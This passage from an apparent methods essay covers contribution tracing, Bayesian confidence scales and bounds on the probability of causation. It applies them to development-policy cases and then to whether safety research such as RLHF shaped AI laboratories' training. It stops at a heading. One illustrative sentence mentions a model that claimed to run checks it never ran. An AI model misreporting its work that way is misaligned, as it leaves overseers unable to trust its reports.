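Other people should then challenge the estimates. A former employee might object that managers at this laboratory attach any available safety result to decisions they have made for other reasons. If this persuades the evaluator to raise her estimate of the Type I error to 0.15, finding the memo would increase her confidence only to 0.80. This argument should come before anyone has seen the memo, because an evaluator who has just found the document she hoped for will be tempted to overrate it.

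The evaluator collects the evidence and updates her confidence in the claim with Bayes' rule. She will probably repeat some of these steps, since the evidence may lead her to reword the claim. Befani expects evaluators to move back and forth between theory and evidence, and her published cases show how much a claim can change.

### A scale of words for confidence

Many evaluators are reluctant to give an exact probability, such as 0.60, for finding a memo. Befani lets them choose a phrase that represents a range of probabilities instead.

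| Level of confidence | Range if the evaluator leans toward "true" or "will find it" | Range if the evaluator leans toward "false" or "won't find it" |
|---|---|---|
| Practical certainty | 0.99–1 | 0–0.01 |
| Reasonable certainty | 0.95–0.99 | 0.01–0.05 |
| High confidence | 0.85–0.95 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Cautious confidence | 0.70–0.85 | 0.15–0.30 |
| More confident than not | 0.50–0.70 | 0.30–0.50 |
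| No idea | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ranges narrow toward the extremes, partly because Befani thinks people perceive confidence on a roughly logarithmic scale, and partly to match the 95 and 99 percent levels common in quantitative social science. She objects to Fairfield and Charman's 30-decibel threshold for decisive evidence because she sees no reason to hold qualitative research to a much higher standard than quantitative research. She equates 95 percent confidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, or just under 13 decibels. The comparison is loose, since a 95 percent level in a statistical test limits false positives and is not the probability that a claim is true.

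When an evaluator states her confidence in phrases, she updates using both ends of the probability range each phrase stands for. Suppose she has high confidence of finding an item of evidence if the claim is true (a probability of 0.85 to 0.95) and reasonable certainty of not finding it if the claim is false (a 0.01 to 0.05 probability of finding it). The likelihood ratio is then between 17 and 95. From a prior of 0.50, finding the item gives a posterior between 0.94 and 0.99, which is mostly within the range for "reasonable certainty".

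The result is less clear for the laboratory's system card. The investigator gave the citation of the paper a sensitivity of 0.40 and a Type I error of 0.04, which correspond to "more confident than not" and "reasonable certainty" that the citation would be missing. Each phrase covers a range of values, so the ratio could be anything from 6 to 50, and the citation would raise confidence from 0.41 to somewhere between 0.81 and 0.97. That range touches three levels on the scale. Befani advises reporting the level that covers most of the range, here "high confidence", or the lowest level if the evaluator wants to be careful, here "cautious confidence". Most of the uncertainty comes from Type I error, because the same phrase covers 0.01 and 0.05, and the evidence is five times as strong at 0.01 as at 0.05.

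### Amman: a toolkit published after the strategy

The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organization in London, published a toolkit for analyzing cities in crisis. Befani and Stefano D'Errico investigated whether it had influenced the city government of Amman, in Jordan. They soon found that the toolkit had come out a month after the city's resilience strategy, the document it was supposed to have influenced. Their claim went through five versions:

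1. The toolkit influenced the city government.
2. The toolkit influenced the city's resilience strategy.
3. A draft of the toolkit influenced the strategy.
4. The draft influenced the research methods of an aid organization, whose findings informed its recommendations to the city about the strategy.
5. The aid organization's team used templates from the draft to write its interview protocols, and its interviews led to the recommendations that informed the strategy.

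The publication dates rule out a claim about the published toolkit but not one about the draft.

The final version has three links, and Befani started each at 0.50.

| Link | Evidence | Sensitivity | Type I error | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft toolkit shaped the interview protocols | 11 of 15 protocols contain text that matches the draft | 0.05–0.50, depending on the type of protocol | 0.00001–0.0005 | Above 0.99 |
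| The team used the protocols in the research behind its recommendations | Someone last opened the protocol files around the time fieldwork began | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| The recommendations shaped the strategy | About 650 words in both are almost identical | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.999 |

Befani estimated that a city government influenced by the recommendations would copy 650 words only one time in 100, but that the same words would appear by coincidence only one time in 100,000. On these estimates, the match is 1,000 times more likely if the recommendations influenced the city than if it was a coincidence. The aid organization could instead have copied the city, but the text is missing from the version of the strategy that preceded the organization's study and appears in both later versions.

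The middle link is much weaker. The evaluators hoped to find wording from the protocols in the recommendations but found none, so they turned to the team's shared file system. Befani reasoned that a team that used the protocols would probably have opened them just before fieldwork and then worked from saved copies, while people who did not use them would have had little reason to open them then.

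Befani's 0.79 reflects the file record but not the failed search for matching wording. If the team had used the protocols, some wording might have had a one in five chance of carrying over, and almost no chance otherwise. The failed search would then lower confidence from 0.79 to 0.75. The prior matters more than the failed search. Teams usually write interview protocols in order to use them, so a prior of 0.80 would be reasonable, and the file record would raise that to 0.94.

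The whole claim is true only if all three links hold. Multiplying Befani's posterior probabilities for the links gives about 0.78, so the two near-certain links add almost nothing to the confidence that the toolkit reached the strategy.

Even an evaluator who was certain of every link could not say whether the toolkit had changed the city's decision, because the aid organization might have made the same recommendations after interviews based on different questions. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges more generally that the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate a program's net effect.

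### Malawi: several documents and one policy

Befani also describes an evaluation of how Malawi came to adopt a national environmental policy. A funder wanted to know what part its grantee, the Centre for Environmental Policy and Advocacy, had played. The Centre had written a review of similar countries' policies and a position paper that argued for specific content in the new policy. But the United Nations Development Programme had produced its own policy review early on, and the government's consultants, mostly academics, had written an issues paper, then a white paper, then a draft policy that was very close to the white paper.

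The evaluators at first claimed only that the Centre had affected the policy, and then that its two documents had. They later noticed a gap between the issues paper and the white paper, and found that officials and members of parliament had consulted communities and civil society groups during it. Their final claim was therefore that the Centre's position paper influenced the issues paper, and that the Centre organized or coordinated events that gathered comments for the white paper.

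Befani uses the case to show how a claim becomes more precise, but gives no probabilities for it. To judge which document influenced the issues paper, an evaluator would look there for proposals that appeared in the Centre's position paper but not in the United Nations review. A proposal that appeared in both the position paper and the review could have come from either. The evaluator would need separate evidence about the events, because the Centre could have been essential to the consultation without supplying any of the ideas that came out of it.

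### Uganda: a share raised from $5 to $10

Tourists pay for a permit to see mountain gorillas in Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, and local communities receive part of the fee. The Uganda Wildlife Authority decided to raise their share from $5 to $10. In 2016 Befani, D'Errico and colleagues examined whether the Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network led by IIED, had influenced the decision.

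The group and its partners had studied why people still used the park's resources illegally after years of conservation and development projects. They found that an important reason was that local people thought the benefits of conservation were shared unfairly. The group's chairman wrote to the authority asking for the share to rise from $5 to $10. A member of both the group and the authority then championed the change.

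| Claim | Befani's final confidence |
|---|---|
| The group did the research and reached this finding | 0.9998 |
| The group used the finding to ask for the increase | 0.988–0.9997, depending on how far the letter and the board minutes repeat each other |
| The group contributed to the decision, influencing its content and perhaps its timing | 0.994 |
| The authority relied on somebody else's research | 0.011 |
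| The authority was already considering a similar change, without knowing the details or the urgency | None reported |

The range for the request comes from Befani's way of handling evidence that partly repeats itself. The letter has a sensitivity of 0.50 and the board minutes recording the same request have 0.60, both with a Type I error of 0.01. Combining the two as if they were independent gives 0.9997. But someone who has written such a letter is likely to raise the subject at a meeting, so Befani weakens the second item. She moves its sensitivity and Type I error each a quarter of the way toward the other, to 0.45 and 0.16, which gives 0.993. Repeating the adjustment gives 0.988. She offers this rule of thumb because judging each item in light of all the earlier ones is cumbersome.

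For the third claim, that the group contributed to the decision, Befani treated four items as independent: conversations about the research, the letter, the minutes, and the absence of a rival research report. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 165. She gave the minutes a Type I error of 0.05, reasoning that a group without influence would hardly have proposed exactly the change that the board went on to approve. But given the letter, we should expect a group member to make the same request at the board meeting, whether or not the board was going to listen. A Type I error of 0.50 for the minutes would reduce the combined ratio to 16.5. Confidence would still be 0.94, but the chance that the group made no contribution would rise from less than 1 percent to about 6 percent.

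The fifth claim matters most to a funder who wants to know whether the money made a difference. Befani gives one item of evidence for it, a written record that the board was considering a similar change before the group began lobbying. This evidence has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a Type I error of 0.10. Finding the record would raise the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.83, and not finding it would lower the probability only to 0.36, so the claim would remain a serious possibility either way. The claim is compatible with the group having contributed, because the group may have supplied the details and the urgency.

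### Adding up weak evidence in Brazil

The evidence in the Amman and Uganda cases included letters, minutes and copied text. In a study of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, Brandao and Befani had to rely more on pieces of evidence that were individually weak. One of their claims was that agreements not to buy cattle from deforesters had led large ranchers to clear less forest.

| Evidence | Sensitivity | Type I error | Ratio |
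|---|---|---|---|
| All the major slaughterhouses buying in the area signed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Ranchers said they could not go on as before, and said this of no other policy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Slaughterhouses spent more than $1 million on bringing their suppliers into compliance | 0.77 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| A public meeting was hostile to environmentalists, and one held a month later, after an embargo on cattle, discussed how to stop deforestation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |

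Each item has a ratio below 4, but their combined ratio is 28, which raises confidence from 0.50 to 0.97. Befani thinks people are bad at judging this without a formula. She cites an experiment in which people drew 12 balls from one of two bags without knowing which. One bag was 70 percent red and the other 30 percent red. People who drew eight red balls and four blue ones estimated, on average, a 0.7 probability that they had the mostly red bag, but the correct figure was 0.97.

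The ball example is easier than the rancher case because each draw is independent and everyone knows what is in the bags. In the Amazon, the government was also cracking down on illegal ranching and restricting credit to large landholders around the same time. Either policy might have changed what people said at public meetings, even if the cattle agreements had done nothing. Brandao and Befani argued that the sources were independent because ranchers and slaughterhouses are different groups that would not normally coordinate. That is a good argument against collusion, but a shared cause could still have influenced both groups.

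### Invented numbers

The most common complaint about the method is that evaluators make up the probabilities. Befani replies, much as Humphreys did, that evaluators make these judgments anyway and that using numbers makes them visible. She also lists better sources than one evaluator's opinion. The best is a frequency, such as how often two unconnected organizations publish matching text. Another is a computer simulation. In one study's simulations of a flu epidemic, infections stayed at or below 27.5 percent of the population in 53 percent of runs when the vaccine worked perfectly, 9 percent when it was 90 percent effective, and none when it was 80 percent effective. Evaluators can read the sensitivity and Type I error directly from such figures, but nobody has a comparable model of how a laboratory decides to change its training.

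Evaluators who have neither can ask a group of experts. The experts may not talk to each other at all, may have controlled exchanges through the Delphi method, or may discuss openly in a procedure called SHELF. SHELF participants agree on the lowest and highest plausible values before dividing up the range between them. Befani favors adapting SHELF for evaluation, but had not fully tested this when she wrote.

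Errors in the estimated probabilities matter most when the evidence is moderately strong. In the Amman case, nobody can know whether the chance of 650 words matching by coincidence is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000, but the second figure would still give a posterior of 0.99. But if the Type I error of the file record were 0.40 instead of 0.20, confidence in that link would fall from 0.79 to 0.65.

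Evaluators who don't want to use numbers can sort the evidence into the four tests and use a table that Befani based on an evaluation of a British electricity program. A claim that passes a smoking-gun test has strong support if it fails no hoop test, and the evidence is contradictory if it fails one. Befani shows that evaluators using the table can miss large differences in confidence. One pair of results that would count as contradictory cancels out and leaves confidence at 0.50, while another pair with the same labels lowers it to 0.13, a fairly clear rejection of the claim.

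### Evaluators who favor their client's claim

Evaluators' clients usually hope to hear that their programs worked. Befani writes that this can bias the result because evaluators may search harder for favorable evidence, read ambiguous evidence as favorable, or forget evidence that does not fit. Contribution tracing guards against this mainly by requiring evaluators to judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false.

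She also tells readers to distrust low estimates of Type I error and sensitivity. An evaluator who wants to confirm a claim has a reason to set both too low, because a low Type I error makes any evidence the evaluator finds look strong and a low sensitivity makes missing evidence look harmless. A list that contains only favorable evidence is another warning sign.

Her own cases need this scrutiny. IIED published the Amman toolkit and led the Ugandan network. D'Errico, who worked on both evaluations, was IIED's lead for monitoring and evaluation, and two of the other three people who wrote up the Ugandan case also worked there. The team still rejected its first claims about Amman and reported the weak middle link, which suggests it was not only looking for good news. But IIED's staff were judging how likely the authority was to have acted without IIED's network, and an outsider might have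 thought it more likely.

Befani recommends a prior of 0.50 to evaluators who want to "let the evidence speak for itself". This is a subtler form of the problem, because 0.50 is not neutral if most such claims turn out to be false. With a prior of 0.10, the Amman file record would raise confidence only to 0.29.

### Confidential records and scarce skills

Strong evidence about a decision is often in emails, minutes and internal drafts, which organizations are reluctant to show outsiders. Befani advises evaluators to explain in detail how they will handle sensitive material, and to find people in the organization who expect to learn something from the evaluation. In her experience this mostly works, though it can take time.

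She worked with organizations that had agreed to take part. A laboratory has less reason to let a critic's funder read its messages, and may have good reasons to refuse, such as trade secrets. If an evaluator could not have seen certain records, their absence counts for little as evidence. An evaluator with access to only one side, such as the research group's own emails, will find plenty of signs that the group tried to influence the laboratory and almost none of how the laboratory decided.

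In 2021 Befani warned clients that trained evaluators were hard to find and that the method was difficult to learn at first. She suggested that only the lead methodologist, and ideally whoever reviews the work, needs to understand Bayes' rule, while everyone else can answer questions such as "How surprised would you be to find this if the claim were false?" She expected the cost to be about the same as for an ordinary case study. That seems optimistic for a team's first attempt, given how long Fairfield and Charman needed for one Chilean reform.

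### Would two teams reach the same answer?

Befani claims that the method makes findings more reliable, meaning that a second team repeating the work would be more likely to get the same result, because it can follow every step and see where it disagrees. This is sensible, but a team that can see the first team's numbers may just adopt them. Testing the claim would require two teams to make their estimates separately from the same documents, and her report does not include such a test.

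Her scale gives an idea of how closely evaluators would need to agree in such a test. Suppose one evaluator has cautious confidence that the Amman file record would exist if the team had used the protocols, and cautious confidence that it would not exist otherwise. With the middle value of each range, finding the record raises that evaluator's confidence in the link from 0.50 to about 0.78. For a second evaluator who is one level less sure on both counts, "more confident than not", it rises only to 0.60.

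With four independent items of that strength, the first evaluator would reach 0.993 ("practical certainty") and the second 0.84 ("cautious confidence"). The evaluators agree on the direction of every item and differ by at most one level on its strength, but a client who saw only the final phrases would think they had found different evidence.

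## How much a clue can show: formal causal models, since 2015

An evaluator using contribution tracing can become almost certain that every step in a claim took place and still not know whether the change would have happened without the research. Suppose the invented laboratory's training team read the outside paper in March, repeated its experiment in April, and removed the training signal in May because of the result. The test file, minutes and decision memo all survive and are genuine. But if a review already scheduled for late May would have caught the same fault, the laboratory would have removed the signal before the June release even without the paper.

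Records of the steps are weak evidence on whether the paper was necessary, because a laboratory that was going to remove the signal anyway might well leave the same records. Its engineers would also read the paper and run the experiment, perhaps more eagerly than engineers who saw no problem. So the test file can have a high likelihood ratio for the claim that the steps happened and a ratio near 1 for the claim that the paper was necessary. A few political scientists and statisticians have worked out how much evidence about the steps can show about the second claim.

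### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the probability that an outcome which did occur would not have occurred without the supposed cause. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022), in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, introduce it with the example of Ann, a girl who took a medicine and is healthy. Trials have shown that the medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. They argue that even perfectly precise trial results can only narrow the probability that Ann is healthy because of the medicine to between one half and one.

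The same problem arises with laboratories. Suppose laboratories drop a training signal 60 percent of the time after a paper like this one and 30 percent of the time without one, and that which laboratories get a paper is effectively random. (Both percentages are invented.) Each laboratory behaves in one of four ways, but the two percentages don't determine how many behave in each way. The table shows the two extremes for 100 laboratories.

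| How the laboratory would behave | If papers caused as few of the removals as possible | If papers caused as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the signal only if a paper appears | 30 | 60 |
| Drops it either way | 30 | 0 |
| Drops it only if no paper appears | 0 | 30 |
| Keeps it either way | 40 | 10 |

In both columns, 60 laboratories drop the signal if there is a paper and 30 if there is not. In the first column, the paper made the difference for 30 of the 60 that dropped it, so the probability of causation is 0.5. In the second, it made the difference for all 60, so the probability is 1. Nobody can observe the same laboratory both with and without the paper, so more data of this kind cannot narrow the range.

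If A is the rate of the outcome with the cause and B the rate without it, the probability of causation is at least (A − B)/A, or zero if that is negative, and at most (1 − B)/A, or 1 if that is larger. Both limits fall when the outcome is common without the cause. If 90 percent of laboratories dropped the signal after a paper and 60 percent without one, the probability of causation would lie between 0.33 and 0.44, so the paper would probably not have been necessary in any given case.

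The third row of the table contains laboratories that would drop the signal only if nobody criticized it, perhaps because their managers hate to be seen giving way. A few such laboratories may exist, but 30 in 100 is hard to believe. If there are none, the probability is exactly 0.5. The low end of the range is therefore more realistic here, and a skeptic will use it too.

The formula also holds only if papers are as good as randomly assigned, and in practice they are not. Researchers write about faults that are becoming visible, which are also the faults that laboratories fix. If the laboratories that attracted a paper would have dropped the signal 50 percent of the time without it, rather than 30 percent, the range becomes 0.17 to 0.83.

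### Causal graphs and the ways a laboratory might respond

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, who drew the square of process-tracing tests, wanted to combine such rates with clues from inside a case. In *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs 2015), the researcher states how likely each clue is under each kind of response, and Bayes' rule then combines the clues with data on many cases. The paper applies this method to the origins of electoral systems and the causes of civil war. Their 2023 book, *Integrated Inferences*, derives the strength of each clue from a causal model instead of having the researcher state it directly.

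The investigator first draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to what it may affect. For the laboratory, the simplest graph is paper → internal discussion → decision. It has no arrow directly from the paper to the decision, so the paper could affect the decision only through the discussion.

For each arrow, the investigator then states how likely each of the four kinds of response is. A paper might prompt a discussion that would not otherwise have happened, prevent one that would have, or make no difference because the discussion would happen either way or not at all. The discussion could affect the decision in the same four ways. Combining the possibilities for the whole graph gives a list of complete stories about the laboratory, each with a probability. The investigator discards every story that contradicts the evidence. The probability that the paper caused the removal is then the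 total probability of the remaining stories in which it did, divided by the total probability of all the remaining stories.

In the chapter *Process Tracing with Causal Models*, Humphreys and Jacobs work through a graph of this shape. At each arrow they give a positive effect a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three responses 0.2. If we know only that the cause and the outcome both occurred, the probability that the cause produced the outcome is just under 0.39. Learning that the middle step occurred raises this probability to 0.44, and learning that the step did not occur lowers it to 0.25, so neither finding would change many people's minds.

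The four tests follow from the model. If the investigator is sure that papers never prevent discussions, the discussion becomes a hoop test, since the paper could not have caused the removal without one. If the investigator thinks that discussions would rarely happen without a paper, and removals would rarely happen without a discussion, the discussion becomes more like a smoking gun. The strength of a clue therefore depends on how laboratories respond to papers and to discussions, which people can at least investigate.

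### Clues that tell nothing

The graph also shows when a clue is uninformative. Suppose the investigator already has reliable minutes of the discussion and then finds the calendar invitation for it. The invitation depends only on whether the meeting took place, which the investigator already knows, so it adds nothing about why the laboratory dropped the signal. Humphreys and Jacobs take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl the general rule that a clue can be informative only if some path on the graph still connects it to the unknown quantity after allowing for everything already observed. If the invitation also listed "cut grading costs" as an agenda item, it would be connected to the manager's motives as well and could be informative.

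What the investigator already knows can make a clue more or less useful. An investigator who learns only that a paper exists learns nothing about how this laboratory responds to papers. One who knows that the laboratory dropped the signal can rule out that it would have kept the signal with or without a paper. Learning of the paper then also rules out that the laboratory would have dropped the signal only if no paper had appeared. Conversely, in the chapter *Clue Selection as a Decision Problem*, a butler's lack of motive is no use to a detective who already knows that the butler had no opportunity.

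Even a clue that passes the graph test is worthless if the investigator was certain to find it. If papers like this always prompt a discussion, and no laboratory drops a signal without one, then a laboratory that received the paper and dropped the signal must have held a discussion. The investigator can deduce this without the minutes, so finding them adds no evidence.

Finally, a middle step may be uninformative if the cause was not as good as randomly assigned. *Mixing methods*, another chapter by Humphreys and Jacobs, compares two models of data in which the cause worked entirely through the middle step. In the model that included the cause's randomization, the probability of a causal effect was 0.81, rising to 0.83 if the step was present and falling to 0.53 if it was absent. In the model that left this out, the step gave essentially no guidance. In the laboratory's case, a visible fault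 may have prompted the paper, the discussion and the decision separately. Minutes of the discussion fit that explanation as well as they fit the paper's influence.

### Broken chains and complete chains

Dawid and his co-authors asked what evidence about intermediate steps could show at best. They assumed that the cause acts only through a single chain of steps, that each step either happens or does not, that there is no confounding, and that the investigator knows exactly how often each step follows from the one before.

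Three invented versions of the chain from paper to discussion to decision show the range of possibilities. All three give the same overall rates of 60 and 30 percent.

| How the chain works | Probability of causation before looking | If the discussion took place | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper always prompts a discussion, and no laboratory drops the signal without one | 0.50 | 0.50 | Cannot happen |
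| Only the paper ever prompts a discussion, and every discussion ends with the signal dropped | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The paper raises the chance of a discussion from 25 to 75 percent, and a discussion raises the chance of removal from 15 to 75 percent | 0.50 to 1 | 0.53 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The second row shows the ideal case. A laboratory that discussed the signal would not have done so without the paper, and 30 percent of laboratories that hold no discussion drop the signal anyway, so the chance that this laboratory needed the paper to drop the signal is 0.70. A laboratory that held no discussion was in the same position as it would have been without the paper, so the paper cannot have caused it to drop the signal.

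Dawid and colleagues proved that, however long the chain, evidence that every step occurred can never raise the lower limit above the share of cases in which the outcome would be absent without the cause, which is 0.70 here. If more than half of laboratories would drop the signal even without a paper, evidence about the intermediate steps cannot meet the civil courts' standard of showing that the paper was more likely than not to have been necessary.

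They conclude that evidence about steps can support hoop tests but not smoking-gun tests. The middle step can become a smoking gun in Humphreys and Jacobs's model because they allow a further assumption, that discussions and removals never happen regardless of the step before. Past rates would justify that assumption by showing that nobody holds a discussion without a paper and nobody removes a signal without a discussion. But then nobody removes a signal without a paper either, so the removal alone would prove the paper's role and the minutes would be superfluous.

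The other half of their result, that a broken chain can rule out causation, depends on further assumptions. In the third row, if no discussion took place, the probability that the paper caused the laboratory to drop the signal could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. The laboratory may have trusted the paper and dropped the signal at once, whereas without the paper its engineers would have discussed the signal and decided to keep it. To rule the paper out as a cause, the investigator must know that papers never prevent discussions or that discussions never lead engineers to keep a signal they would otherwise drop.

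The investigator must also know that the paper could not have caused the change by another route. If an angry customer had read it and complained to a manager, the engineers' silence would not show that the paper had no effect. In *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017) accept that it is not always reasonable to assume a cause acts only through a single chain. They found that when it also acts in other ways, taking account of the chain may give a higher or lower upper limit on the probability of causation than ignoring it, and they advise using the smaller of the two.

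### Why longer chains help so little

Researchers might naturally respond by looking for more steps. Mahoney describes the hope that, as they observe more links, each becomes less questionable until the causal process is plain. Dawid and his co-authors agree that each link becomes more secure, but point out that each also adds a place where the chain might have broken. The paper caused the removal only if every step caused the next, so the probabilities of the links have to be multiplied together.

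Suppose every link in a chain is equally strong and the overall rates are again 60 and 30 percent. Finding the one intermediate step in a two-link chain raises the lower limit from 0.50 to 0.55. With five links and all four intermediate steps found, each link is at least 0.89 likely to be causal, but the lower limit for the whole chain is only 0.58. With unlimited steps, all found, it approaches 0.60. Doubts about individual links add up over a long chain, as the slides for *The Use of Clues* point out.

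The article's preprint, *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019), uses a row of 121 dominoes to show where to look for evidence. The fall of each domino raises the chance that the next will fall from 0.005 to 0.995. If somebody knocked over the first and the last is down, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 0.46. An investigator who can check one more domino learns almost nothing from the second, which was almost certain to be down. Finding the middle one down raises the lower limit to just over 0.50. Even finding all of them down raises it to only about 0.55, because any domino might have fallen by itself. By this reasoning, evidence from April, midway between the paper and the decision, is more useful than proof that someone downloaded the paper the day it came out, provided that the steps are about equally strong.

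### Evidence from outside the chain

The limit of 0.70 applies only to evidence about the steps. Facts about the laboratory from before the paper appeared can give a more certain answer. Suppose that 70 of every 100 laboratories have no review of their training signals planned and drop a signal only if a paper appears. The other 30 have a review planned that will remove the signal with or without the paper. If 30 of the 70 respond to the paper by dropping the signal, the overall rates are still 60 percent with the paper and 30 percent without it. But for a laboratory that dropped the signal, knowing whether a review was planned shows with certainty whether it needed the paper.

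One planning document from February would therefore settle the question, which a complete set of messages from April could not do. This certainty requires that laboratories without a planned review never drop the signal spontaneously. If 5 percent of them did, the lower limit would be 0.88 instead of 1, still well above 0.70. Dawid and his co-authors stress that their example of certainty is extreme and meant only to show what is possible. They nonetheless find that knowing the conditions under which a cause works generally offers more than knowing the steps through which it works.

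### Cartwright's catalogue

In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, Cartwright lists the kinds of evidence for a single cause, which she illustrates with the emetic. Indirect evidence rules out other causes, and four kinds of direct evidence concern the supposed causal relationship itself. Evidence of intermediate steps is only one of the four. The other three have a different place in a causal graph, so the 0.70 limit does not apply to them.

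| Kind of evidence | Type | Its place in a causal model of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| No other causes at work | Indirect | Lowers the rate at which laboratories like this one drop the signal without a paper |
| Helping factors in place | Direct | Shows whether this laboratory could respond to a paper at all |
| Intermediate steps | Direct | The chain itself |
| Side effects of the cause at work | Direct | A consequence of the paper's influence that lies off the main chain |
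| Character of the effect | Direct | A more exact description of the outcome |

Ruling out other causes can give strong evidence of causation. Suppose that, when there has been no savings round, complaint or internal finding, laboratories drop a signal 3 percent of the time without a paper and 40 percent of the time with one. The probability of causation is then at least 0.92. Like Scriven's modus operandi method, this reasoning assumes that the list of other causes is complete.

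The character of the effect looks like equally strong evidence but can mislead. The laboratory removed exactly the signal in the paper and kept closely related ones. If 30 percent of laboratories make that exact change after the paper and 3 percent make it without the paper, the probability that the paper was necessary for the exact change is at least 0.90. Without the paper, though, the laboratory might have removed all the related signals too. The paper would then have been necessary for the details of the change but not for the removal of the signal, and the funder probably cares about the removal.

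Cartwright mainly disagrees with the question, since she does not think a cause has to be necessary for its effect. She also does not think that establishing a cause requires a comparison. Juries convict people without finding a matching case in which the defendant behaved differently. Investigators attributed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a failed seal, and NASA flew again with redesigned boosters.

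She proposes replacing the counterfactual with a set of equations for the individual case. One works backward from the outcome, writing down at each stage the previous step, the helping factors it needed, and whatever else could have contributed. Adapting Mackie's account of the house fire, she defines a cause as an indispensable part of one of the combinations that contribute to the outcome. If the combination that included the paper produced the removal in early May, the paper was a cause, even though the review would have led to the removal two weeks later.

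She also has a good objection to the 60 and 30 percent used to calculate the bounds, which is that they come from other laboratories. California cut school class sizes in 1996 after a successful trial in Tennessee. In her simplified account, the trial's average result did not carry over because Tennessee had spare classrooms and trained teachers and California had neither. A laboratory with an unusual budget or an unusually stubborn manager may likewise be nothing like the average.

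The reply to Cartwright is that her equations already contain the counterfactual, because anyone who could write them down in full, including the term for the planned review, could work out what would have happened without the paper. She doesn't claim that we can make them very complete, and she offers no rule for how much evidence is enough, adding that no other method has one either. An investigator who fills in only the paper's part of the equations has shown that the paper could have contributed to the change, but still has to look for evidence of the planned review to find out whether the paper made a difference.

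### The mechanism as evidence

In *Process Tracing Methods*, Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen defend tracing the steps more directly. They treat a mechanism as a system of interlocking parts that passes causal force from the cause to the outcome, where each part is somebody or something and what it does. "An engineer showed the training lead that the model had claimed to run checks it never ran, and the lead withdrew her objection" comes close to describing a part, whereas "A discussion took place" does not, because it leaves out who did what to whom. On this view, an investigator who finds good evidence for every part has observed the cause producing the outcome and needs no comparison with a world in which the paper never appeared.

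This complaint about the formal results is reasonable, because they reduce each step to a yes or a no, while much of what makes a document persuasive is its content. Minutes that only record that a meeting took place don't settle whether the paper played a role, but minutes in which the lead says "we were going to keep this signal until we saw the April result" are direct evidence about what she would have done otherwise.

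Dawid and his co-authors can answer that such a remark is valuable because it is evidence about the laboratory's plans, which lie outside the chain. A detailed account of how the engineer convinced the lead does not show that nobody else would have convinced her in May. More detail also divides the process into more steps, and the arithmetic of long chains still applies if the claim is that the paper was necessary.

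If the claim is only that the paper contributed, Beach and Pedersen have the stronger argument. The engineer's demonstration changed the lead's mind whether or not a review was coming, and their method is well suited to showing that. If the claim is that the laboratory would have kept the signal without the paper, the useful part of the same evidence is what it shows about the situation before the paper arrived: what the lead's objection was, why she held it, and whether anyone else was already trying to change her mind.

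## Did safety research change how AI laboratories train models? Cases from 2017 to 2026

An investigator could read all of the invented laboratory's minutes, test files and planning documents. An investigator studying OpenAI or Anthropic usually has only papers, blog posts, system cards and the recollections of people who worked there. These records are fairly good evidence that a piece of research came before a change and that the same people worked on both, but poor evidence of what the company would have done without the research.

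Three changes in training make reasonable test cases: rewarding models for answers that people prefer, asking models to misbehave during training so that they won't do so later, and choosing not to score a model's written reasoning. Nobody knows how often laboratories would adopt such practices without the research, so the verdicts here are in words rather than numbers.

### Rewarding answers that people prefer

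In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good behavior and adjusts it to earn more reward. A video game has a built-in score that can serve as the reward, but there is no automatic score for how helpful an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead choose which of two outputs they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its predictions as the reward.

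Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and video games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They estimated that 5,000 human judgments took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. OpenAI later applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Other companies' assistants also use RLHF, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists it among the techniques used to train that model.

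The claim to test is that the work Christiano and his colleagues began in 2017 helped lead OpenAI to train InstructGPT on human comparisons. A stronger claim is that without this work, companies would not have been training assistants this way by 2022. Much of the evidence for the first claim is irrelevant to the second.

Most of this sequence is Christiano's account, from *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a post he published two months after ChatGPT's release.

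| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Christiano first writes about the approach |
| 2017 | He joins OpenAI full time and publishes the paper on robots and games. A trial on a small language model does not look promising enough to expand |
| 2018 | Geoffrey Irving starts a larger team at OpenAI to apply the method to language models |
| 2019 | The team finishes its first project |
| After 2019 | Irving leaves for DeepMind and Christiano takes over. The team improves the method until it seems ready for products, and some members form a separate team under Ryan Lowe to put it into them |
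| Early 2021 | Christiano leaves, and Jan Leike takes over the original team |
| 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper in March and releases ChatGPT in November |

Other records confirm parts of this. The InstructGPT paper cites the 2017 paper as a source of its technique. Researchers often cite famous papers out of courtesy, but Christiano and Leike are authors of both papers, so the later team certainly knew the earlier work, which passes the hoop test. In December 2021, the podcast host Daniel Filan introduced Christiano as someone who had come to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). ChatGPT was still a year away, so neither man had a reason to exaggerate a role in it. But Filan may well have got the detail from Christiano, in which case it is an earlier statement from the same witness rather than independent confirmation.

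The smoking-gun evidence is that the product team grew out of the research team. If the 2017 work had played no part, it would be very surprising for the group that did it to have supplied the people who put the method into OpenAI's products. On Befani's confidence scale, the contribution claim is a practical certainty.

#### Product demand

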